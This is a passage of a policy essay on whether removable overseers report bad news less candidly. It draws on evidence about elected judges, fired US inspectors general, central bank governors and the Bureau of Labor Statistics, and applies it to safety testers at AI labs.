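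Their explanation is that the public is more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short than one that was too long. If an offender commits another crime after a short sentence, newspapers may report it, but few people apart from the prisoner complain when a sentence is too long. A judge who worries about the next vote therefore has a reason to be harsher, even if voters dislike both kinds of mistake. By the same reasoning, overseers in a lab would have a reason to be lenient, because executives notice a delayed launch sooner than a missed danger.

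Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges face election every four years and may have opponents. They had data on 265 judges and concentrated on 18,447 cases of assault, murder, rape and robbery. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or about half a year for an average sentence of 67 months. Judges also became 50% more likely to exceed the range in the state's sentencing guidelines.

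Judges in their last term before retirement showed no such pattern. They sat in the same courts and heard the same kinds of case, but did not face another election. This comparison is the most useful one for the question of removability, although retiring judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as age.

Prosecutors' elections probably do not explain much of the sentencing pattern in Washington. Most states elect their prosecutors, and *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) found that more people go to prison in prosecutors' election years. If prosecutors push for tougher plea deals before an election, judges could appear harsher without changing their behaviour. But Berdejó and Yuchtman found that the mix of cases did not change systematically over a judge's term, and that sentence lengths changed sharply at the end of judges' electoral cycles but not at the end of other officials'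 cycles.

The results may not apply elsewhere. Huber and Gordon later studied Kansas, where some counties hold contested partisan elections for judges and others hold yes-or-no votes. They found the pattern only in the counties with partisan elections. Dippel and Poyker, in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, looked at ten states and found it only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. They argued that judges become harsher where elections are competitive, but mostly not where a challenge is unlikely. Pennsylvania doesn't fit this explanation well, because its sitting judges have no opponents.

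If Dippel and Poyker are broadly right, a formal power of removal has little effect until people expect it to be used. Overseers whom a lab can dismiss at will might be quite candid if the lab has never dismissed anyone over a warning, then become less candid after the first such dismissal, even though their contracts stay the same. A survey of labs' employment terms would not reveal this change.

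*Electoral Connection in Court* found that judges whose districts were becoming more conservative did not change their sentencing, and won re-election less often as a result. Elections in these districts changed who the judges were rather than how individual judges behaved. The same can happen in a safety team when managers replace the people who object most.

These studies show that a person's punishment can depend on the date of the judge's next election, which is hard to defend on any theory of sentencing. They do not show that the longer sentences were worse. Voters may have been right to want them, in which case the judges were too lenient early in their terms. The studies also cannot show whether an insecure job makes people conceal facts, because a sentence is a decision rather than a report.

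### Silence without a threat

People often withhold bad news even when they have no job to lose. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested for it in a 1970 experiment. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tried to rule out the influence of how the recipient had previously treated the messenger, of their roles, and of any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Dibble (2008) described the reluctance as a robust finding in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, a dissertation with three further studies.

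*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a 1970s field experiment in which people could pass on bad news with almost no risk of punishment. Researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for an addressee the finder did not know. When the news was important, finders sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad, except in Madrid. When it was trivial, they treated both kinds alike. This is worrying for safety oversight, where the most important messages tend to be bad news, although finding a stranger's postcard is very different from having a professional duty to report.

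*It's More Than Self-Presentation* tested whether people are reluctant to share bad news because they fear looking bad. If so, they should be less reluctant when they don't have to face the recipient. The 309 participants had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good news, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a concern for appearances.

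Tenure rules would not remove this kind of reluctance. A safety tester with a guaranteed job may still hate telling colleagues that a year of their work has a dangerous flaw. A lab could make this easier by requiring testers to report every result in a standard form, so that nobody has to decide whether to raise a bad one. The form would not help testers raise a suspicion that no test has confirmed yet.

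This reluctance also makes it harder to attribute silence to removability. If testers at a lab report only 80% of the problems they find, some of the other 20% might go unreported even if nobody could dismiss the testers. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare these testers with others who do the same work in secure jobs.

### Testing removal directly

Xu and Ziegenfuss came close to such a comparison in a 2008 experiment with 185 internal auditors. As Eller summarises it, auditors were more likely to say they would report fraud when whistleblowers could get a cash reward or a long-term employment contract. The effect was stronger among those who scored lower on a test of moral reasoning. This suggests that job security can encourage people to speak, but the contract was a reward for reporting. Tenure protection covers overseers whether or not they report anything, so it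 gives them less reason to fear speaking without rewarding exaggeration. The auditors were also describing what they would do, with no real job at stake.

A lab could run a more direct test by guaranteeing two years' pay to a random half of its testers, whatever they reported, and leaving the others under at-will removal. It could then plant known flaws in some of the models they examined and count how many each group reported. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, who proposed that employers secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. Because the lab would know about every planted flaw, it could measure failures to report that normally leave no trace. To separate candor from skill, it would also have to check the testers' logs for flaws they had found but not reported.

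Few labs have enough testers for such a test to give reliable results, and testers in the two groups would talk to each other. A similar spillover between groups may have happened in Gujarat, where tentative evidence suggests that auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Testers might also report more carefully if they suspected that some flaws were planted.

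Even a successful test would measure only the effect of a guarantee, not what happens to a team after a manager dismisses one of its members. Nobody can reasonably dismiss overseers at random to see whether their colleagues go quiet, so that evidence has to come from dismissals made for other reasons.

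## Inspectors general before and after mass firings

On January 24, 2025, President Donald Trump fired 17 of the US government's inspectors general, the largest recent set of such dismissals. Their offices must report publicly on their work every six months, so outsiders can compare reports from before and after the firings. But over the following year the offices also lost staff, a long government shutdown interrupted their work, and Trump gave some of the vacant posts to political allies. Any of these could have led the offices to report less bad news, even if nobody was afraid to report it.

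### How the office works

Most inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, one of several reforms Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. The Senate committee behind the act saw an inherent conflict of interest in letting the manager of a programme control the people who audit it. Federal departments, commissions and other bodies now have 70 inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

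Each inspector general reports every six months to the head of the agency, who has 30 days to send the report to Congress. The head may add comments but cannot alter the report, according to *Inspectors General* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The head also cannot stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, except in some national security and law enforcement matters. Inspectors general hire their own staff.

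The rules on removal are much weaker. The president can remove the inspector general of a Cabinet department or other large agency for any reason, but must send Congress that reason in writing 30 days beforehand. A Cabinet secretary cannot fire the department's inspector general, but can ask the president to do it.

At 35 of the 70 offices, mostly in smaller agencies, the agency's own leadership appoints and removes the inspector general, much as an AI lab's managers appoint and remove a safety team. If a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to a removal. The Postal Service's inspector general has far stronger protection, with a seven-year term and removal only for cause, which also requires the agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate regulatory commission. Comparing how bluntly this office and the others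 report would be useful but would prove little, because it is one office in an unusual agency.

Robin Kempf and Jessica Cabrera, who study inspectors general, distinguish the independence these officials have in law from the independence they have in practice. For decades they had more in practice than in law. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, describes the legal protections against removal as "super-thin". It attributes inspectors general's independence mainly to customs that Congress tended to defend, such as keeping them on when a new president took office. Laguarda (2021) points out that the law does not define independence, and argues that inspectors general lose some of it when they take on work that resembles the agency's own programmes, a threat that no rule on removal would address.

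### From 1981 to 2022

The original act let the president remove an inspector general at any time and required only that he tell Congress why. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he removed all of the roughly 15 serving inspectors general and said that he wanted to choose his own. After members of both parties objected, he reappointed about five of them. Reagan removed a larger share of the inspectors general than Trump did in 2025, although *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) calls the 2025 mass firing unprecedented. In 1981, however, the office was barely two years old, and it was not yet customary for inspectors general to stay on under a new president.

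In 2008 Congress required the president to give his reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general instead of afterwards. This gave members time to object, but they could not block the removal, and the law set no standard for the reasons.

Trump tested that gap in 2020. He fired the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint over Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the State Department's inspector general, who was investigating the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo. He told Congress only that he had lost confidence in them, and refused to say more when members asked, according to The Washington Times (2025). The timing suggests punishment, although a president could lose confidence in an inspector general for other reasons.

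Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general. It also restricted who could fill a vacancy, because Trump had put loyalists into some of the posts he had emptied. The deputy now takes over by default. The president can choose someone else, but only from the staff of an inspector general's office, and must notify Congress 30 days in advance.

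### The firings of 2025 and the court's answer

The 17 inspectors general learned of their dismissal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit eight of them brought. Their agencies then cut off their access to offices and computers. Congress had received no notice. The White House later called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

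The timing makes it hard to read the mass firing as punishment for particular reports. American Oversight, which opposes the firings, notes in *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* that several of the 17 came from agencies that had examined companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president. But Musk's companies deal with many parts of the government, so a group of 17 inspectors general would probably include some from those agencies by chance.

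A firing two weeks later looks more like retaliation. Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), published a report on the harm caused by the administration's dismantling of the agency. The president fired him the next day and gave no reason. Eichenthal and colleagues call this retaliation, and no other explanation seems more likely. Martin's case is evidence of what can happen to a candid inspector general, but it doesn't establish whether others became less candid afterwards.

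In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in the lawsuit that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, since he had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons. But she refused to reinstate the eight plaintiffs. A court normally orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) reported that Reyes did not think the loss of 30 days' work qualified. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the proper notice and removed them again a month later.

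Government lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. Their practical argument is that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if the president can choose the people in it. An inspector general with subpoena powers and a guaranteed job might also abuse those powers. In 2024, other inspectors general recommended that President Biden consider removing Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, for misconduct. Cuffari kept his job, so the power to remove inspectors general at will did not lead to the removal of one whose peers had lost confidence in him.

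Reyes did not decide whether the limits were constitutional, and she postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission. The president won that case in June 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment motions, which would let her decide the remaining claims without a trial. She had not ruled on back pay by late July. Although Reyes thought it obvious that the president had broken the law, none of the plaintiffs had won back a job or any pay eighteen months after the firings, and inspectors general still in office could see that the statute would do little for them.

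### Fewer reports, with several possible causes

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) provides the most systematic evidence on what happened next. It covers the inspector general offices in Cabinet departments, where Trump had fired 11 of 13 inspectors general. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the first half of the fiscal year, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. Audits examine programmes, while investigations examine people who may have committed fraud or other misconduct. The average office also had 19% fewer staff by the end of May 2026 than in December 2024.

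The loss of staff could account for most of the average decline, because an office that loses 19% of its people and keeps working at the same pace will issue 19% fewer reports. But investigations fell much further in the three offices with the deepest staff cuts:

| Office | Staff | Investigative reports | Investigative reports per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% | −7% |
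| Treasury | −31% | −55% | −35% |
| Education | −28% | −54% | −36% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% | −45% |

The last column is a rough calculation because the staff figures date from two months after the reports. The Partnership offers a simpler explanation for the pattern than fear among investigators. Most investigations are optional, so a short-staffed office drops them first and keeps the work that the law requires. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a nervous office would also cut optional investigations first, since an optional inquiry into a named official is the easiest work to avoid starting.

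The shutdown is another possible cause. It lasted 43 days in October and November 2025, or about 24% of the half-year that the Partnership studied. If every office had stopped work completely and never caught up, the shutdown alone would have reduced output by 24%, and the shutdown and the loss of staff together could have reduced it by 38%. This is an upper limit because not every office stopped completely. The declines in the average office were well below it, so the shutdown and the loss of staff could explain them without any effect from fear.

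Publication delays followed a similar course. Reports for the six months ending in September 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, twice as long as usual. The average returned to normal for the next six months, which suggests that the shutdown caused much of the delay. But the Department of Homeland Security's report for the earlier period took nine months to appear, and the Partnership was still waiting for the next one in mid-August.

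The study counts reports without grading them, as the Partnership acknowledges, so a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a whole department. The Partnership sees little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. A change in what the offices investigate would be more worrying, because an office could stop examining its department's leaders, open more cases against people who cheat on benefits, and appear more productive than before.

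Eichenthal and colleagues complain that inspectors general have mostly been judged by arrests, indictments and money recovered, and that their work has changed little in fifty years. They want inspectors general to take on more ambitious work, such as helping agencies serve vulnerable people better, and to be judged by results. An office judged by totals has a reason to prefer many simple fraud cases to one difficult inquiry into why a large programme is failing. This incentive existed long before 2025, so the reports from 2020–2024 are a poor standard of full candor, even though inspectors general were more secure in practice in those years.

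### New appointees and edited reports

There is less evidence about the content of reports, but it is more revealing. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, a news investigation from August 2026, draws on interviews with 11 current and former staff and on drafts of some reports. Many of the most serious accounts concern the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Trump fired the inspector general and replaced him with Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins.

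The drafts show that Mason removed entire sections from at least one report before publication. The removed sections described how a loss of primary care doctors had affected the department's health system. Mason told staff the subject was outside the report's scope. She also ended the office's preliminary alerts, which had warned the public about especially alarming problems before a full report was ready. Two people told NOTUS that she did so after Collins's office complained that the alerts distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed ending the alerts but said they were burdensome and had little effect.

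Mason's office also stopped offering to brief congressional committees before releasing reports. She limited what reports said about staff shortages. She told NOTUS that medical staff's concerns were "hearsay" and that she was waiting for the department to set out its workforce plans. She maintains that her office is independent, and says that she passes Collins's concerns on to her staff but makes the final decisions alone. The White House told NOTUS that the president was restoring integrity and transparency, and that his nominees were highly qualified.

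Editors also cut material from reports for good reasons, and the leaked drafts do not show whether the missing sections were accurate. But the drafts do show what an overseer's staff had found alongside what the office published, and evidence on silence usually lacks such a record. Mason does not deny the main changes and disputes only whether they made the office less independent. All of these changes reduced or delayed what Congress and the public heard. A new head who shared the department's view of its problems was enough to cause this, without anyone in the office having to be frightened.

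The Defense Department's new inspector general, Platte Moring, who had been a political appointee in Trump's first term, provides a similar example. According to Executive Functions, he froze a staff proposal to review military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, because he wanted to consult the department's leaders and feared that the review would become political. In April 2026 his office also declined to examine an army helicopter flight near the home of the musician Kid Rock. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026) reports that the office wrote in a letter that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had authority to end such a review and had decided not to pursue the matter.

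Political loyalty does not always make an inspector general lenient. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, became the Labor Department's inspector general in December 2025 and has since appeared at a campaign event with Trump. NOTUS reported that he almost immediately fired the career investigator leading an inquiry into the labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer. Yet Executive Functions found that his office had pursued the inquiry aggressively, and that her chief of staff and his deputy had resigned as a result. Chavez-DeRemer has since left her post too, but by August the office had not published its report.

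Removal can reduce candor in several ways, and the evidence is strongest for replacement of the overseer. That evidence comes from a handful of offices, but it includes documents and partial confirmation from Mason herself. The Senate has confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, most of whom have ties to the administration, so the same effect could extend beyond Veterans Affairs and Defense, though D'Esposito's case suggests that a nominee's politics aren't enough to predict it.

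### Frightened staff

Fear is plausibly part of the explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly what unnamed people told reporters. One senior official told NOTUS that career officials temporarily running offices were "scared to death to do anything". An employee in the Education Department's office said nobody there wanted to speak up. Larry Turner, whom Trump fired as the Labor Department's inspector general, said his successor's behaviour made staff reluctant to write certain things.

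Similar accounts from several offices deserve some weight. But unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, and fired officials have an interest in criticising their successors. Most accounts also describe a mood rather than specific findings that were withheld, so they cannot show how much went unreported.

One of the more specific accounts came from a GAO employee, who told NOTUS that colleagues were discussing how the administration would view certain reports and spending extra time on their tone. GAO belongs to Congress and the president cannot fire its head, so its staff are more secure than an inspector general's. If the employee is right, people may soften their wording because they fear other kinds of retaliation, such as a loss of cooperation or funding, which tenure protection would not prevent.

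There is less evidence that staff have become cautious because they cannot tell which conduct puts them at risk. At the Education Department's office, Terry Harris moved from a senior post in investigations to one in technology, and so lost her law enforcement status. A colleague told NOTUS that the move had left agents worried about doing anything that put them "on anyone's radar". Nobody had lost a job, and the office declined to comment on the employee's concerns. This reaction fits the idea that an unexplained removal makes people cautious about everything, but the evidence is a single colleague's account of one reassignment.

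The offices have clearly lost knowledge. They are a fifth smaller, and the eight plaintiffs alone had decades of experience under several administrations. It is much less clear how much of this loss the firings caused, because the administration also restricted hiring and sought to cut the offices' budgets, and federal employees were leaving throughout the government. Some auditors may have left because they did not want to work for a political appointee, but the staff totals do not record why people left.

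### Acting officials

Because Trump has filled only some of the vacancies, career officials are temporarily running many of the offices. These acting inspectors general ought to be the most vulnerable to pressure, since the president can replace them without waiting for the Senate. GAO's examples of threats to judgement include an acting inspector general who fears dismissal over a report that management dislikes.

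In a GAO survey published in 2018, most permanent inspectors general did not think acting ones were inherently less independent in their own thinking, but most thought acting ones appeared less independent. These were opinions about colleagues, and GAO did not compare the reports that acting and permanent officials wrote. Appearances can still affect what an office learns, and GAO warned that whistleblowers may stay away if they suspect an acting inspector general will reveal their names to the agency's managers. The 2022 law reduced that risk by limiting the acting job to people who already work for an inspector general.

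Executive Functions argues that this part of the 2022 law has worked better than most people realise. Trump appears to have followed it each time he replaced a deputy with an acting head he chose himself, while denying that Congress could bind him. As a result, loyalists run only a minority of the offices. The essay concludes that a career official on a temporary appointment is now, on balance, a better watchdog than a confirmed nominee who sees the job as supporting the president.

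Events at the Defense Department support that conclusion. Before Moring's confirmation, the acting inspector general was Steven Stebbins, a career official. He published a report that was very critical of Hegseth over the use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military operations, even though Hegseth had promised months earlier to overhaul the inspector general's process and the president could have replaced Stebbins. Moring, whose position was formally stronger, froze the boat-strike review. Executive Functions attributes the difference partly to the Senate, where the armed services committee's leaders from both parties had asked for the Signal report. No similar request supported a review of the boat strikes.

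These two cases count against any simple rule that candor rises with job security, but two officials in one department are too few to show that acting watchdogs are generally more candid. It mattered here who held the post and that a powerful audience wanted the report.

In 2025 René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, told Congress that officials were obstructing the office's review of the effects of large staff cuts at the department. Rocque also raised the "unreasonable denials and delays" with the education secretary, Linda McMahon. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported that the president replaced Rocque soon afterwards. If the aim was to silence the complaint, it failed, because the office's final report on the staff cuts devoted a whole section to the information it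 could not get.

### When agencies withhold information

Inspectors general have had a right to agency records since 1978, and Congress strengthened it in 2016, but agencies have still withheld records. The watchdog at the Department of Homeland Security said the department delayed or denied more than 20 of its requests within six months of 2025, sometimes giving "management preference" as the reason. In August 2026 the Education Department's watchdog reported that the department would not provide even an organisation chart.

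A refusal does less damage if the watchdog reports it publicly, as the Education office did, because readers then know how little they can rely on a clean report. But if a watchdog never starts a review, it has no report in which to disclose a refusal. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had decided against starting a couple of reviews in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere".

In Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards, managers share more with a friendlier overseer. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, has made a similar case for working closely with the department. He told staff that Congress had meant watchdogs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary", and that their independence was supposed to reduce friction. If working closely with the department gave his office records that a more distant watchdog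 could not get, it might find more, which would offset some loss of candor. NOTUS gives no example of this, and the office issued 59% fewer investigative reports than before.

Cuffari's experience suggests that a political connection does not guarantee access. Trump had appointed him in his first term, yet in March 2026 Cuffari wrote to Congress that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. He had been investigating a $220 million advertising campaign about deportation. With the letter he included a response from the department's general counsel, who had urged him not to communicate with Congress about the matter. Members of both parties questioned Noem about the campaign and the obstruction, and Trump then fired her over the campaign. Executive Functions suggests that Cuffari could be so blunt because the White House already wanted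 her gone.

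## Central banks, forecasters and statisticians under political pressure

The effects of political pressure are easier to see at central banks than at inspector general offices, because central banks set interest rates in public. Politicians have a lasting reason to press governors for lower rates, which tend to raise growth quickly while the resulting inflation arrives later, sometimes after an election.

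### Measuring independence

Researchers first measured central bank independence by reading the laws. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored central bank laws from 0 to 1 on each of 16 criteria. On dismissal, a law scores 1 if it has no provision for removing the governor and 0 if the government can remove the governor at will. Other criteria cover the governor's term, the bank's goals and how much it may lend to the government. The bank's overall score is a weighted average.

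Limits on lending make up half of the score. The four items about the governor together make up a fifth, so the dismissal rule counts for a twentieth, and a country that switched from the rule that best protects the governor to at-will removal would lose only 0.05.

Governments may also ignore the law. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) gives the example of Argentina, where a president could remove the central bank's governor only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and only with a commission's consent. By law, Argentina's central bank was considerably more independent than New Zealand's. But in January 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed the governor, Martín Redrado, on her own authority after he refused to use the bank's reserves to pay foreign debt. He went to court, but resigned three weeks later.

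Cukierman and colleagues counted how often central bank governors changed. If governors leave much more often than their terms imply, somebody is probably pushing them out. But a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades, so low turnover does not prove independence. A link between high turnover and high inflation does not prove that interference causes inflation either, since governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high. The count also does not distinguish planned retirements from dismissals.

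### Why governors left

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examines the reasons for 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. Eleven of the banks are in advanced economies, counting the euro area as one, and 17 are in emerging markets.

They first set aside changes that followed the normal rules and drew no press reports of a quarrel with the government or political favour towards the successor. All three authors then independently read the news about the remaining cases. They did not count departures over personal scandals as political, such as the Swiss governor's resignation in 2012 after his wife's currency trade. This left 50 political changes, or 38% of the total. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies.

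A change of governor could count as political because of how the old one left or why the government chose the new one. India's change in 2016 counted, although nobody dismissed Raghuram Rajan. For two decades, governors there had received a two-year extension after their first three years, but Rajan left without one after a series of public attacks on him.

Forecasters expected long-term inflation to stay close to the official target in countries with no political changes, but to exceed it by more than two percentage points where such changes were the norm. Their expectations did not vary in this way with legal independence scores.

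Badly governed countries may have both more political changes and more inflation, so this comparison does not show that one causes the other. Bolhuis and colleagues therefore followed countries for two years after a political change was announced, and compared them with countries that had no change of governor around that time. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, for events that affected all of them in the same month, and for how each economy had developed over the previous three months. They also left out political changes during wars, currency pegs and IMF rescue programmes.

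After a political change of central bank governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and forecasters expected higher inflation. Economic growth also rose for a while. Forecasts of government deficits hardly moved, so higher public spending probably wasn't the cause. Interest rates did not change notably after routine changes of governor. The estimates for inflation are imprecise, but the average rise over the first year was statistically significant.

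Bolhuis and colleagues found no significant sign that inflation had started to rise before governments announced they were replacing central bank governors. It should have if governments had simply replaced governors during crises that were already pushing up prices. Exchange rates did move beforehand, however, so currency trouble may have prompted some of the changes.

The results depended heavily on the successor. In the study, orthodox governors use conventional tools, follow clear rules such as an inflation target, and keep their distance from the government's finances. Unorthodox governors are more willing to experiment or to coordinate with the government.

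| Outcome | Routine change | Political change, orthodox successor | Political change, unorthodox successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | No notable change | Lower in the second year | Lower on average over two years |
| Interest rate rise that forecasters expect for each extra point of expected inflation | 0.73 points | 0.59 points | 0.49 points |
| Rise in one-year inflation expectations after inflation comes in one point higher than forecast | 0.36 points | 0.45 points | 0.94 points |
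| Five-year inflation expectations after two years, relative to similar countries | Unchanged | Broadly unchanged | About 1 point higher |

The difference between the last two columns may be exaggerated. The study classified governors using news coverage of their whole terms, so some may have been labelled "unorthodox" because they let inflation rise. Even so, the results suggest that the choice of successor matters at least as much as the removal. The same was true at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the new inspector general cut sections from a report.

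The study can't isolate the effect of removability, because it combines forced departures with political appointments. It also misses governors who kept their jobs by giving in to pressure, for example by cutting rates. Their countries may even end up in the comparison group. The threat of dismissal could therefore have a large effect that the study does not detect.

### Appointing allies

A government that cannot easily dismiss a central bank governor has more reason to appoint a loyal one. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested whether governments act on this incentive, using 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each new governor's independence from biographies, international press coverage and a survey answered by 262 of the 587 economists they contacted.

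Over this period, many countries passed laws to protect their central banks from politicians, but appointments did not become more independent. Where a bank had gained control of monetary policy, stronger legal protection for its governor was associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues interpret this as governments trying to undo the reforms. The tendency was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or receiving IMF support, perhaps because outsiders were watching.

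An increase of one standard deviation in a governor's independence rating was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. But the study warns that political appointments may be a response to high inflation and strained public finances rather than their cause. The economists surveyed may also have rated some governors partly on what they did later. Investors did not have that hindsight, but government bonds still gained slightly more when the new governor was more independent.

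The same could happen at an AI lab. If a chief executive appoints the safety lead but cannot dismiss them, the executive has a stronger reason to pick someone who rarely objects. A tenure rule that leaves the appointment to the executive could therefore make the job more secure without making warnings more likely.

### Turkey after 2018

In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used powers from a new constitution to delete the central bank governor's five-year term from the law by decree. The following year he fired the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had refused to lower interest rates.

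His successor, Murat Uysal, cut the bank's main rate from 24% to 8.25% within a year. Erdoğan dismissed him too, in November 2020, and appointed Naci Ağbal, who raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan removed Ağbal in March 2021, two days after his last increase and less than five months after appointing him. The next governor cut rates again while inflation was rising.

According to EconoFact, Turkish inflation averaged 14% in 2017–18 and 63% in 2022–23. Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic raised inflation almost everywhere in the later period, but few countries came close to Turkey's level. The dismissals at the central bank probably contributed by making low interest rates possible, although one country's history is not enough to show how much.

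The decree would barely have changed Turkey's legal independence score. On the 1992 scale, a five-year term earns half a point on an item that makes up a twentieth of the total, so removing the term lowers the total by 0.025. If the decree also moved the dismissal rule from the safest score to the least safe, the total would fall by 0.075 altogether. Anyone comparing the scores might therefore have missed the change that made the later dismissals possible.

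Erdoğan also replaced the head of Turkey's statistics agency in January 2022, weeks after it reported annual inflation of 36%. A group of independent Turkish economists had put the figure at 83%, so critics already suspected the agency of understating inflation. Unlike the governors, who had lost their jobs over decisions, the agency's head was responsible for reporting figures.

### Accounts and forecasts

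Studies of central bank governors measure interest rate decisions and provide little evidence about whether anyone concealed a risk. To study candor, researchers need reports they can check against the facts.

*(Why) Do Central Banks Care about Their Profits?* (Goncharov, Ioannidou and Schmalz, 2023) found that central banks were much more likely to report a small profit than a small loss. The two should be about equally common if nobody were managing the results. The gap was wider where political pressure was greater and where the governor could be reappointed. The auditors in Gujarat produced a similar pattern when they reported pollution just below the legal limit.

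A governor who hopes for another term has a reason to avoid a loss that politicians might criticise. However, countries that allow reappointment may differ in other ways, and some banks may have avoided losses by changing their policies rather than their bookkeeping. Their accounts would then be accurate, but the wish to look good would have distorted their policies.

Budget forecasts allow a more direct check, because the actual deficit eventually becomes known. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. This pattern fits Maskin and Tirole's model, which predicts more pandering when the truth will take longer to emerge, although sincere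 optimism would also produce larger errors over longer periods.

In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that euro area governments with deficits above the limit of 3% of national income tended to forecast a rapid improvement that did not come. These forecasts let them put off painful cuts while appearing to follow the rules. The bias was smaller in euro area countries where an independent institution provided budget forecasts.

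Many countries now have a fiscal council, a public body outside the finance ministry that prepares or checks forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and complied better with their budget rules. The study calls this evidence tentative. Governments that want honest forecasts are probably more willing to create a council, so some of these countries might have had better forecasts without one.

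It is also unclear which feature of a council helps. Its members may speak more freely because the finance minister cannot easily dismiss them. The council also gives the public a second opinion, which may discourage the ministry from publishing an implausible number, much as repeat measurements made it riskier for Gujarat's auditors to invent readings. If the second opinion matters more, an AI lab might gain more from having outsiders repeat its tests than from protecting its own testers.

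### The labour statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The law gives commissioners a four-year term but allows the president to end it early.

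Career staff produce the monthly job estimates before the commissioner sees them, and the estimates often change as late survey responses arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau's data, but withdrew the nomination in September. William Wiatrowski, a career official, ran the bureau in the meantime.

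The bureau continued to publish bad news after Trump fired its commissioner over weak jobs figures. Five weeks after the firing, in early September, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020. Days later, it estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had previously reported. This estimate was a weaker test of the bureau's candor than the monthly figures, which covered Trump's own time in office, because most of that year fell under his predecessor, Joe Biden.

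These reports count against the idea that a dismissal quickly silences an entire organisation, though the bureau was unusually hard to silence. It announces publication dates in advance, so a missing report would be obvious. It also follows published methods and divides the work among many people, so a frightened official who wanted to make the figures look better would need several others to cooperate. Fear can more easily affect the reports of lab testers, who often have to decide for themselves what to test and whether a strange result deserves a mention.

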